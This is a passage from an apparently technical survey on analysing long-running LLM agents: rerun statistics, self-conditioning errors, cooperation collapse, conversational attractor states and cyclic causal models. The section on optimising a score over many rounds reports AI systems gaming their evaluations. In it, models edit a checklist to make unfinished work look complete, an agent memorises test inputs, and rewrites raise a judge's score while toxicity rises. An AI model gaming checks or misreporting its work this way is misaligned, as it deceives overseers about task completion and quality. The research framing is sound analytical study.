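Even with perfect replay, an agent may succeed on one rerun and fail on the next. Suppose that it succeeds in 60% of reruns with one history and 40% with another. With n reruns for each history, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n + 0.4 × 0.6 / n) = √(0.48 / n)

With 20 reruns of each version, the standard error of the difference is 15.5 percentage points, so the 20-point difference is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 100 reruns of each, the standard error is 6.9 points and the difference is 2.9 standard errors. The researcher needs about 94 reruns of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% under the same conditions takes about 384 reruns of each.

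DoVer's three reruns are too few to settle individual cases. If an edit raised the chance of success from 40% to 60%, at least two of three reruns would succeed 65% of the time, but this would also happen 35% of the time with an edit that made no difference. Small samples also affect estimates of the point of commitment. With 20 reruns, a late step that rescues 10% of runs will usually look no different from one that rescues none, so the method may select an earlier step.

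Testing every step of a 30-step run with 100 reruns from each step would take 3,000 reruns and 46,500 agent steps, if the reruns end at the same point as the original. Resampling a passage of written reasoning requires only the model, but each of these reruns also needs its own copy of the environment. Using the same random numbers in both versions can reduce the noise, but only until their texts diverge.

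Researchers need fewer reruns if they study the average effect of a type of history instead of the cause of a single failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed experiment would run each version three times from 288 different states, and they expect it to detect differences of 8 to 10 points. It could show that errors in the history usually hurt an agent, but not that they caused any particular failure. Such averages also require independent cases. *CatchBench* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro partly because its documentation doesn't show which failures came from the same original run.

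### Model internals across turns

All the experiments so far treat the language model as a black box. Very little research appears to examine the model's internals across several turns of an agent's run, and the closest studies examine a different model from the one that acted.

Zheng and colleagues studied models that read a finished trajectory and name the faulty step. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each step. On the shorter trajectories, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time with any prompt, while the best probe found it 48% of the time. They then looked for attention heads that focus on the faulty step and for others that determine the answer. Pushing the second group towards the step chosen by the first raised the model's own accuracy to 30%. Because this intervention takes place in a single forward pass over fixed text, it shows what a model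 reading the trajectory can find but not what the agent was computing when it made the mistake.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, learn how successful runs usually develop in a space of hidden vectors, then flag the steps of a failed run that depart from this pattern. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that uses attention patterns. Neither approach intervenes on the agent, so an unusual step may be a consequence of the error rather than its cause.

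The edits to the Sokoban network's plan are still a better example of an experiment on an acting agent's internals, but that network is tiny and only plays a simple game. In a language-model agent, a change to an activation at turn 3 can affect turn 9 through the words the model writes, the changes it makes to the world, or the keys and values in its cache. If the software discards the cache between turns and rebuilds it from the text, only the first two routes remain. The same edit to the same model can therefore have different effects in two frameworks, and a researcher has to know how each one handles the cache before comparing them.

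## Drift and repetition over long runs

An experiment that changes one step and measures the next can miss patterns that develop over hundreds of steps. Extrapolating from one step to many usually requires assuming that every step is like the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues spell out this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. It then has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. The formula fails if a model's earlier output makes later errors more likely, an effect that single-step tests can't detect.

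### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add the word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

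The decline in accuracy could come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them worse. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. The histories differed in their errors but not in their length, so this is strong evidence that the errors matter.

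A simple calculation shows how much such feedback can raise a model's error rate. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time after a history with no errors, and each percentage point of wrong answers in the history adds 0.9 percentage points to that rate. The error rate then approaches 10%, because 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 10%. It rises very slowly because each new turn hardly changes a long history. The expected rate is 4.7% after 100 turns and 6.6% after 10,000, so even a 100-turn test would show less than half of the eventual error rate.

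Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Many current agents also reason before they act, so results on the running-total task probably overstate the problem for them. But an agent often has to build on its earlier work, and Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks too.

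Long runs can also fail without a rise in the error rate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely notice or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that compared possible futures recovered wherever the first error occurred. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run, which a constant error rate wouldn't produce. To test for self-conditioning, a researcher varies the errors in the history and scores the next step. To test for recovery, the researcher inserts one error and lets the run continue to the end.

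### Histories that discourage cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In these games, a player can gain by exploiting the others, but all do better if everyone cooperates. Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

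Their explanation is that one defection provokes retaliation, and a long history keeps both in view for many rounds. To test this, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in one game with invented cooperation, the substitution mentioned in the previous section. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. Since the players still saw 80 rounds, length alone can't explain the collapse. But the substitution both removed defections and added cooperation, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The intervention was also sustained, so players might return to defecting once real rounds filled the history again.

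Differences between runs matter as much as the averages. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. These figures are possible only if the model cooperated often in one run and rarely in the other two. The average therefore doesn't describe either of the two very different patterns the model ended up in under the same instructions.

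Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where it made the most difference, Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds and cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning but 6.9% with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect in the running-total task, probably because old wrong sums are irrelevant to the next addition, whereas another player's past moves are evidence about that player's next move. Liu and colleagues note that the models often used their reasoning to list past defections.

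### Optimising a score over many rounds

The history may also contain a score for each attempt. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score through repeated feedback, without any training, while neglecting or damaging what the score is supposed to measure. Alexander Pan and others introduced the idea in a 2024 paper. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 rewrote tweets in that study to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

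Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four older models and found that toxicity tended to rise in 55% to 85% of runs. If toxicity had no trend, it would still rise in about half of the runs, so the result is weak for GPT-3.5, at 55%, and much stronger for Llama-3.1-405B, at 85%. A language model estimated the engagement, so neither figure shows how real readers would respond.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with human judgement. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds, and another copy acted as the judge, scoring each draft. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse at the end. A third copy, which saw each draft on its own, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore depended on the earlier drafts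 and comments in the judge's context. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

Feedback can also lead a model to an exploit that it would hardly ever find in a single attempt. In one task from *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it saw its reward and reflected between attempts, it did so in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. These rates don't show how often a model would cheat if it could succeed honestly.

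Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in longer tasks. In *SpecBench*, they let coding agents improve a program against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but further rounds of improvement did not close the gap between their visible and hidden scores, and in the worst cases the gap often grew. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but an agent would also produce a gap if it tried honestly to make the features work together and failed.

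Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes a stricter criterion for over-optimisation, which is that the score rises from one step to the next while an independent measure of quality falls. The GPT-3.5 essays come closest to meeting it. In a working system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the score rose but quality stayed the same. An automatic prompt editor learned which keywords a judging model favoured and instructed the target model to begin every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, according to Wahi, but the system identified defects no more precisely. Such an exploit lasts longer than one in a conversation because the edited prompt applies to every later input.

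### Attractors and cycles in text

Researchers often describe the end state of a long run as an attractor. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state or set of states that a process approaches from a region of starting points, called its basin, and returns to after a small disturbance. It may be a single state, called a fixed point, or a repeating sequence of states, called a limit cycle.

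These definitions are easiest to apply when the model sees only its last output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds, so that T(n+1) = P(T(n)). Each text turned out to resemble the one two rounds earlier. They measured this with

τ = 1 − average d(T(n), T(n−2))

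where d is the share of characters that one would have to change to turn one text into the other. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1, but so does a text that never changes, so researchers also need to compare neighbouring rounds. Wang and colleagues did, and found that odd and even rounds formed separate groups.

The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four prompts, alternated between four models, or edited 5% of the text after every round. In the editing test, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. A high τ after an edit doesn't show that the text returned to its old cycle, since it may have entered a new one with different wording. Their procedure encouraged repetition because it kept the most probable of ten paraphrases each time. Choosing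 one at random reduced the repetition.

When the model was also given the previous paraphrase and had to avoid both earlier versions, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The pattern therefore depends on how much of the past the model receives. In a conversation, the model receives all the earlier messages, so the context grows with every message and the full state can't repeat. This means a conversation can't strictly reach a fixed point or a cycle, at least until the software starts to drop old messages. Researchers instead track some property of the latest message, such as its topic or wording. Two conversations that match on this property may still continue differently because their earlier messages differ.

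### Models in conversation with themselves

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions. Anthropic reported that 90% to 100% of the conversations soon turned to consciousness, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the conversations says they then moved to escalating gratitude, and then to what Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss attractor state".

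Later models settled on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of tests from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, but Opus 4.6 mostly discussed whether its own behaviour was a performance, and Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. For Opus 4, consciousness was the main topic in only about 35% of conversations. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier figure, because a conversation can touch on a subject that isn't its main topic.

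Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a vector of 384 numbers and tested whether debates between copies of one model ended in a region of their own. Their separation score is a ratio. The numerator is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, and the denominator is the average squared distance of the model's own final messages from their centre. Every model scored above 1, which they interpret as separation, but this score can't fall below 1. If two models both end at −1 half the time and at 1 the other half, the numerator is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 and the denominator is 1, so the score is 2 even though their endpoints are distributed identically.

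Ko and Geiping's other evidence is better. The debates started in a shared region and moved apart over the turns, even when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region, though not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily pulled. So the end state depends on the pairing as much as on either model. Ko and Geiping call the regions "attractor-like" by analogy.

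### Attractor or common outcome

Many runs can end in the same place without an attractor. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that recursion makes small biases accumulate. Accumulation alone differs from attraction, as two simple loops show:

- h(t+1) = h(t) + 0.1
- h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + 1

If both loops start at 0, both are at 2 after 20 steps. If they start at 1, the first reaches 3 and the second still reaches 2. Adding 1 to the state at step 10 has almost the same effect as starting at 1. Only the second loop has an attractor, but nobody could tell this from the final values of runs that all started at 0.

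A third possibility is that the instructions favour the outcome on every turn, whatever came before. This can be tested by removing the earlier messages before each turn and checking whether the outcome still occurs. Changing the starting point or inserting a disturbance can't rule it out, because the outcome would occur in both cases.

| Explanation | Changed start | One-time disturbance | Earlier messages removed |
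|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions favour the outcome on every turn | Same outcome | No lasting effect | Same outcome |
| Small biases accumulate | The difference remains | The difference remains | The outcome doesn't develop |
| One attractor | Same outcome | The effect fades | The outcome doesn't develop |
| Several attractors | Outcome depends on the start | Small effects fade, large ones may change the outcome | The outcomes don't develop |

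In an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Anthropic's Kyle Fish says that Claude's conversations reached the blissful state even when they began hostile. This counts against accumulation as the only explanation, unless the drift was strong enough to hide the different start. It doesn't show whether the state is an attractor or a constant effect of the instructions. To test this, researchers could give Claude the same instructions at turn 30 with an unrelated history, or insert a few messages about tax law and see whether the old theme comes back.

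The memory experiments suggest that the system has several attractors, since identical settings led to both high and low cooperation. A direct test would replace the players' history once with invented rounds of cooperation, then let real rounds replace the invented ones. If cooperation continued after the players could no longer see any invented rounds, they would have moved from one lasting pattern to another.

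Sampling makes even undisturbed runs differ, so researchers can't expect a disturbed run to return to exactly the same text. In a conversation, a disturbance has faded once disturbed runs differ from undisturbed ones no more than undisturbed runs differ from each other. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a suitable design for measuring what remains of a disturbance, with 1,400 pairs of simulated discussions that share a random seed and differ only in whether one agent's prompt makes it toxic. Testing for convergence also requires a measure of distance between runs. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses one for a different loop, in which models train on text from earlier models. Its measure of the difference between runs with different seeds fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations.

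## Causal models that contain cycles

An attractor describes where a run ends up, not what happens at one step. A causal model can do the same by merging many steps into one variable, which is how the bubble-sort example got its cycle. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions under which a model with cycles predicts exactly one result for an intervention.

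### Equations that hold at the same time

The equations of a cyclic model are constraints that the variables have to satisfy together. One of Bongers and colleagues' examples is a row of masses with springs between them, which friction brings to rest. Suppose two masses sit between walls at 0 and 3, and three identical springs of natural length 1 connect them to the walls and to each other. The forces on each mass cancel when

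- Q1 = Q2 / 2
- Q2 = (Q1 + 3) / 2

where Q1 and Q2 are the positions. Neither position comes first, but only Q1 = 1 and Q2 = 2 satisfy both equations. If someone holds the first mass at 1.4, the equation Q1 = 1.4 replaces the first one, and the second mass comes to rest at 2.2. Holding the second mass at 2.6 instead moves the first to 1.3. The cycle appears only because the model leaves out the movement over time.

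A solution is a set of values that satisfies every equation for a given draw of the noise. A model is uniquely solvable if it has exactly one solution for almost every draw, and the noise then determines a single probability distribution over the variables. Acyclic models are always uniquely solvable, but cyclic ones may not be. In the earlier examples, h = h² has two solutions and h = h + 1 has none.

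The same idea applies to a subset of the model's variables, with all the others treated as inputs. The model is uniquely solvable with respect to that subset if the subset's equations have exactly one solution for every value of the inputs and almost every draw of the noise. In a linear model, this means that I − B has an inverse, where I is the identity matrix and B contains the direct effects within the subset.

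### Two variables that affect each other

The smallest interesting cycle has two variables:

- X = aY + e1
- Y = bX + e2

The noise terms e1 and e2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Unless ab equals 1, substituting one equation into the other gives a single solution:

- X = (e1 + a e2) / (1 − ab)
- Y = (b e1 + e2) / (1 − ab)

An intervention do(X = x) removes the first equation and leaves Y = bx + e2, so raising X by one unit raises Y by b. Regression estimates something else. Its slope is the covariance of X and Y, (a + b) / (1 − ab)², divided by the variance of X, (1 + a²) / (1 − ab)², which comes to

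slope = (a + b) / (1 + a²)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, setting X moves Y by 0.8 per unit, but the regression slope is 1.3 / 1.25 = 1.04. With a = −2 and the same b, the true effect is still 0.8, but the slope is −1.2 / 5 = −0.24, which has the wrong sign. (In this second case the equations have one solution even though repeated updating would move away from it.)

The error arises because Y's noise also reaches X through the feedback. Suppose X is how much an agent tests its code and Y is the code's quality. Testing improves quality, but an agent that sees good code tests less. If the second effect is strong enough, heavily tested code will look worse in the logs, even though more testing would improve any given piece of code. Collecting more logs would make the estimated slope more precise without correcting its bias.

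### An intervention that destroys the solution

A cyclic model may have exactly one solution until somebody intervenes. Consider three variables:

- X = Y + eX
- Y = Z + X + eY
- Z = Y + eZ

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives Y = 2Y + eX + eY + eZ, so Y = −(eX + eY + eZ). The first and third equations then give X and Z. If eX = 1, eY = 2 and eZ = 3, then X = −5, Y = −6 and Z = −3.

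If we fix X at 0, the remaining equations are Y = Z + 2 and Z = Y + 3, which have no solution because Y would have to be 5 greater than itself. The equations can be solved only if we fix X at −(eY + eZ). This is −5 here, the same value X had before the intervention. There are then infinitely many solutions, because any Y will do if Z is 3 greater. With continuous noise, a value chosen in advance will almost never equal −(eY + eZ). Fixing Y avoids this problem because it breaks both cycles.

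The problem comes from the loop between Y and Z, which returns every change to Y at exactly its original size. In the full model, X's equation supplies the constraint that this loop lacks, but the intervention removes that constraint. The model guarantees a single result only if it is uniquely solvable with respect to the variables that the experimenter does not set.

Loops in measured models rarely have a factor of exactly 1, but a factor near 1 is also a problem. If all four coefficients in the example are 0.99 instead of 1, fixing X leaves one solution, and each unit of X moves Y by 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50. If they are 0.98, each unit moves Y by about 25. An error of 0.01 in the measured coefficients can therefore halve or double the predicted effect.

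### Leaving variables out

An explanation of a neural network leaves out most of its variables. Causal modellers call this marginalisation. They solve the equations of the omitted variables in terms of the remaining ones, then substitute the results into the remaining equations. Bongers and colleagues prove that if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to the omitted variables, the smaller model gives the same counterfactuals and the same distributions for the remaining variables, without intervention and after any intervention on them.

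In the three-variable model, hiding Z turns the equation for Y into Y = Y + X + eY + eZ. Y cancels out, so the equation restricts X but doesn't determine Y. Bongers and colleagues call this a self-cycle. Hiding both Y and Z is impossible because a model with only X would have a solution after do(X = 0), whereas the full model has none.

Self-cycles can still be useful. In a standard model of a market, demand D and supply S both depend on the price P, and the price changes until demand equals supply. The equation for the price at equilibrium is P = P + D − S, which is equivalent to D = S. This model has one solution, even if a planner fixes the supply. But if the planner fixes supply and demand at different levels, no price satisfies the equations.

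### Simple models

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. All acyclic models are simple, and so is the model of masses and springs. Fixing or hiding any variables in a simple model, in any order, produces another simple model. The three-variable example isn't simple, because it isn't uniquely solvable with respect to the pair Y and Z.

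We only need to check the subsets in which every variable can reach every other along arrows within the subset. The two-variable model is therefore simple unless ab = 1. For larger linear models without self-cycles, a quick test is to add up the absolute values of the coefficients in each equation. If every total is below 1, the model is simple, because removing variables from an equation cannot increase its total. A model that fails this test may still be simple, as the case a = −2 shows.

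In a simple model, the arrows also keep their usual causal meaning. If a change to one variable affects another, a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. This can fail in other models. In slightly simplified form, one of Bongers and colleagues' examples has four equations:

- A = noise
- B = 1 if A = C, and B = B + 1 otherwise
- C = C
- D = C

Setting A to 7 makes D equal 7, even though no path of arrows leads from A to D. The equation for B has a solution only if C equals A, and C's own equation allows any value, so C must equal A. A program that ran these equations as updates would instead keep C at its starting value and, if A had a different value, count B upwards forever. Solving a set of equations therefore does not always show what a loop with those equations will do.

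### Independence in graphs with cycles

Researchers often test a causal graph by checking which variables are independent in the data. The usual criterion is d-separation. It takes two variables and a set of other variables whose values are known, and examines every path between the two, whichever way the arrows point:

- On A → M → B and A ← M → B, knowing M blocks the path.
- On A → M ← B, the variable M is a collider. It blocks the path unless the known variables include M or something that M affects.

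If every path has a block, the two variables are independent in any acyclic model with that graph, given the known variables. In a cyclic model, they may not be. The following example adapts one from Bongers and colleagues:

- X3 = X1 X4 + e3
- X4 = X2 X3 + e4

X1 and X2 are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise terms are standard normal. Two paths connect X1 and X2, namely X1 → X3 → X4 ← X2 and X1 → X3 ← X4 ← X2. If X3 and X4 are known, X3 blocks the first path and X4 blocks the second, so d-separation implies that X1 and X2 are independent. But the joint density is

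p(x1) p(x2) φ(x3 − x1x4) φ(x4 − x2x3) (1 − x1x2)

where φ is the density of the noise. Once x3 and x4 are known, each of the first four factors depends on x1 or x2 but not both. The last factor depends on both and makes them dependent. When X3 and X4 are both 0, for instance, X1 and X2 have a correlation of −1/3. The factor reflects how strongly the loop amplifies noise, which varies with X1 and X2. In a linear model the amplification is constant, so this problem doesn't arise.

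(In the original version, X1 and X2 can take any value, and Bongers and colleagues describe the model as simple. By their own definition it isn't, since fixing both variables at 1 leaves X3 = X4 + e3 and X4 = X3 + e4, which almost never have a solution. The narrower range avoids this.)

### Strongly connected components and σ-separation

σ-separation repairs the criterion by treating variables in the same cycle differently. A strongly connected component is a largest possible set of variables in which each can reach every other along arrows. In the last example, X3 and X4 form one component, while X1 and X2 are each a component of their own. Under σ-separation, colliders work as before. But knowing a variable M that isn't a collider blocks a path only if the path has an arrow from M to a different component.

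On the path X1 → X3 → X4 ← X2, the arrow out of X3 stays within its component, so knowing X3 no longer blocks the path. X4 is a collider whose value is known, so it doesn't block the path either. σ-separation therefore doesn't falsely imply that X1 and X2 are independent given X3 and X4.

The criterion is reliable if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to each component. An intervention can split a component into parts that don't meet this condition, but in a simple model the criterion stays reliable after every intervention. The proof replaces each component's equations with their solution, which produces an acyclic model with the same distribution.

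That acyclic model can replace the cyclic one only for describing observational data. For the loop with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, it computes X and Y each directly from e1 and e2, with no arrow between X and Y. It fits any amount of observational data perfectly, but it predicts that setting X has no effect on Y, when the true effect is 0.8 per unit.

σ-separation implies fewer independences than d-separation. In a ring of four variables, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, d-separation implies that 1 and 3 are independent given 2 and 4, and that 2 and 4 are independent given 1 and 3. σ-separation implies neither, because it never separates two variables in the same component. If an explanation puts an agent's plan, beliefs and actions in one component, no independence test among those three can provide evidence against the explanation.

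*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) uses components as units of analysis to find the smallest set of predictors that carries the available information about an outcome and keeps the same relationship with it under interventions elsewhere. A variable that shares a component with a direct cause of the outcome may belong in this set even if no arrow connects it to the outcome.

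### Several solutions, or none

Unique solvability excludes any loop that can settle in more than one state. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, drop this requirement for variables with finitely many values. They exclude only models that have no solution for any possible draw of the noise. To assign probabilities, they use a procedure inspired by quantum teleportation, which in its simplest form works as follows:

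1. Cut the cycle at one variable, and give the variables that depend on it a random guess instead of its value.
2. Run the resulting acyclic model.
3. Keep only the runs in which the computed value equals the guess.

The result doesn't depend on where the researcher cuts the cycle. If X = Y and Y = X, and each variable is either 0 or 1, the procedure gives each of the two solutions a probability of one half. In a uniquely solvable model, it gives the usual distribution.

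However, discarding runs can change the distribution of the inputs. Let U and V be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let A ⊕ B be 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they agree. The equations X = Y ⊕ U and Y = X ⊕ V have two solutions when U and V agree and none when they differ. Since the procedure discards every run without a solution, U and V always agree in the remaining runs.

A computer that updated X and Y repeatedly would leave the coins independent. If the coins differed, the loop would cycle through the same four states forever. If they agreed, the loop would either stay at one of the two solutions or alternate between two states that aren't solutions, depending on the starting state. The rule therefore suits a process that actually discards inconsistent runs, but it can be badly wrong about a loop in a running program.

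In the same example, the model has two solutions half of the time and none the other half, so it averages one solution. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the standard formula, which multiplies together the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes, is correct exactly when this average is one. The probabilities can therefore add up to 1 even when some inputs have no solution.

The graphical criterion p-separation applies d-separation to the cut graph and treats the condition for keeping a run as a known variable. Two variables are p-separated if at least one way of cutting the graph separates them. This criterion catches dependences that d-separation misses, including one in an example that Neal published in 2000. In that example, one loop allows a variable to be 0 or 1, and a second loop has a solution only if this variable equals the XOR of two coin flips. The whole model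 has exactly one solution for each draw of its random inputs. Once the variable is known, the result of either flip determines the other, but d-separation implies that the flips are independent. σ-separation also wrongly implies this, because the first loop doesn't meet the condition that σ-separation requires.

| Criterion | Where it is reliable | Independences in the ring of four |
|---|---|---|
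| d-separation | Acyclic models, linear models with continuous noise in every equation, and discrete models in which every set that contains all its own causes is uniquely solvable | Opposite variables, given the other two |
| σ-separation | Models that are uniquely solvable with respect to each component | None |
| p-separation | Models with finitely many values per variable and a solution for at least some noise | Opposite variables, given the other two |

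Computers round a network's activations, so these too can take only finitely many values. But rounding can add or remove exact solutions, and a test that depends on exact values would be hard to run on a real network.

### What data can reveal about a cycle

In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) points out that the same data may come from a direct effect, a hidden common cause or feedback at equilibrium. A causal quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model that the researcher is willing to consider and that produces the observed distribution.

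The effect of X on Y in the two-variable loop is not identified if the noise is normal and its variances are unknown. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the loop produces exactly the same distribution as an acyclic model in which X has variance 3.47 and Y equals 1.04 X plus noise with variance 0.80. Setting X one unit higher raises Y by 0.8 in the loop and by 1.04 in the acyclic model.

Further assumptions can determine the coefficients. If both noise variances are known to be 1, the inverse of the covariance matrix contains 1 + b² = 1.64, 1 + a² = 1.25 and −(a + b) = −1.3, and only a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 fit all three. This assumption is fragile, because measuring X in different units changes its noise variance. Ni gives the same warning about acyclic methods that rely on equal variances.

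Noise that isn't normally distributed helps less than it does in acyclic models. There, as Ni explains, a method called LiNGAM recovers the independent noise sources from linear data, but not which source belongs to which variable. The causal order then settles the matching, and a cycle has no such order. Rearranging the two equations gives

- X = 1.25 Y − 1.25 e2
- Y = 2 X − 2 e1

The rearranged loop also has independent noise and produces the same data, whatever the noise distribution. But in this loop, setting X increases Y by 2 for each unit increase in X. The product of the coefficients is 0.4 in the original loop and 2.5 in the rearranged one, so a researcher who knows that the loop settles under repeated updating can rule out the second.

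Many causal discovery methods use only the independences in the data. Bongers and colleagues report that several algorithms designed for acyclic graphs also work for simple cyclic models, including Fast Causal Inference, which allows for hidden common causes. These methods generally assume that every independence in the data follows from the graph. They also can't determine how the arrows are arranged within a strongly connected component, because σ-separation implies the same independences for every arrangement that keeps the component strongly connected.

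In the two-variable loop, an experiment that fixes X gives b and one that fixes Y gives a, whatever the shape of the noise. In any simple model, if changing X changes the distribution of Y while all other variables are held fixed, then X is a direct cause of Y. But this test can miss a direct cause. If Y = X × e, where X is 1 or −1 and e is 1 or −1 with equal probability, Y has the same distribution whatever the value of X, although X affects Y in every run. Hidden common causes are harder to detect, and Bongers and colleagues knew of no simple test for a hidden common cause of two variables in the same cycle.

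### Patching one variable in a cyclic explanation

Suppose a researcher models an agent as a cycle of three variables, "plan", "belief" and "action", and wants to patch the plan. The cyclic model can represent do(plan = p) only as a sustained intervention, which holds the plan at p at every step, because it has no variable for the plan at a single step.

The equations must have exactly one solution both in the run that supplies the patched value and after the patch. A model that has one solution without a patch may have none or several with one, and a model may have exactly one solution after a patch to the plan but not after a patch to the belief. Bongers and colleagues illustrate their theory with springs and markets, not neural networks, so we cannot assume that an explanation of this kind is a simple model in their sense.

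Patching a variable with the value it already had is a useful control, since it should change nothing in the real system. In the causal model with X, Y and Z, patching X this way leaves infinitely many solutions, so the model can't predict the effect of patching X.

Direct effects are easier to define than total effects. To measure the direct effect of the plan on the action, the researcher fixes both the plan and the belief, so only the action's equation remains to be solved. To measure the total effect, the researcher fixes only the plan, so the equations for the belief and the action must together have a unique solution.

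Steering and patching also give different results in a cycle. In the loop with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, steering X by adding 1 to its equation leaves the feedback in place, so X rises by 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 and Y by 1.33. Patching X to a value one unit higher cuts the feedback from Y, and Y rises by 0.8. With a = −2, steering raises X by only 0.38 and Y by 0.31. For both values of a, dividing the change in Y by the change in X under steering gives 0.8, the same as with patching, so researchers who steer a variable should report how far it moved.

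A real system still produces values when the patched equations have no solution. In the three-variable example, if a program held X at 0 and kept updating Y and Z with the same noise, each would grow by 5 every two passes. The measured effect of the patch would then depend on when the researcher stopped the program, and only a model with a separate variable for each pass could predict it.

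## When a loop can be replaced by the state it settles into

Solving the equations of a cyclic model gives values that are consistent with one another, but a running loop may never reach them. If it does, solving a few equations can replace running hundreds of passes. The equations alone don't determine whether the loop reaches those values, because that depends on how the loop's state changes from one pass to the next.

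### From rates of change to a causal model

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from a system in which every variable has a rule for its rate of change. Take a room with temperature T and a heater with power H:

- rate of change of T = H + 5 − T
- rate of change of H = 4(20 − T) − H

To turn this into a causal model, a researcher proceeds as follows:

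1. Set every rate of change to zero.
2. Label each equation with the variable whose rate it came from.
3. Solve each equation for its own variable, which gives T = H + 5 and H = 4(20 − T).

The room settles at T = 17 with H = 12. If someone holds the heater at 10, the equation for H no longer applies, and the room settles at 15. The researcher needs the labels to know which equation to delete. Deleting the equation for T instead would leave 10 = 4(20 − T), which wrongly gives T = 17.5.

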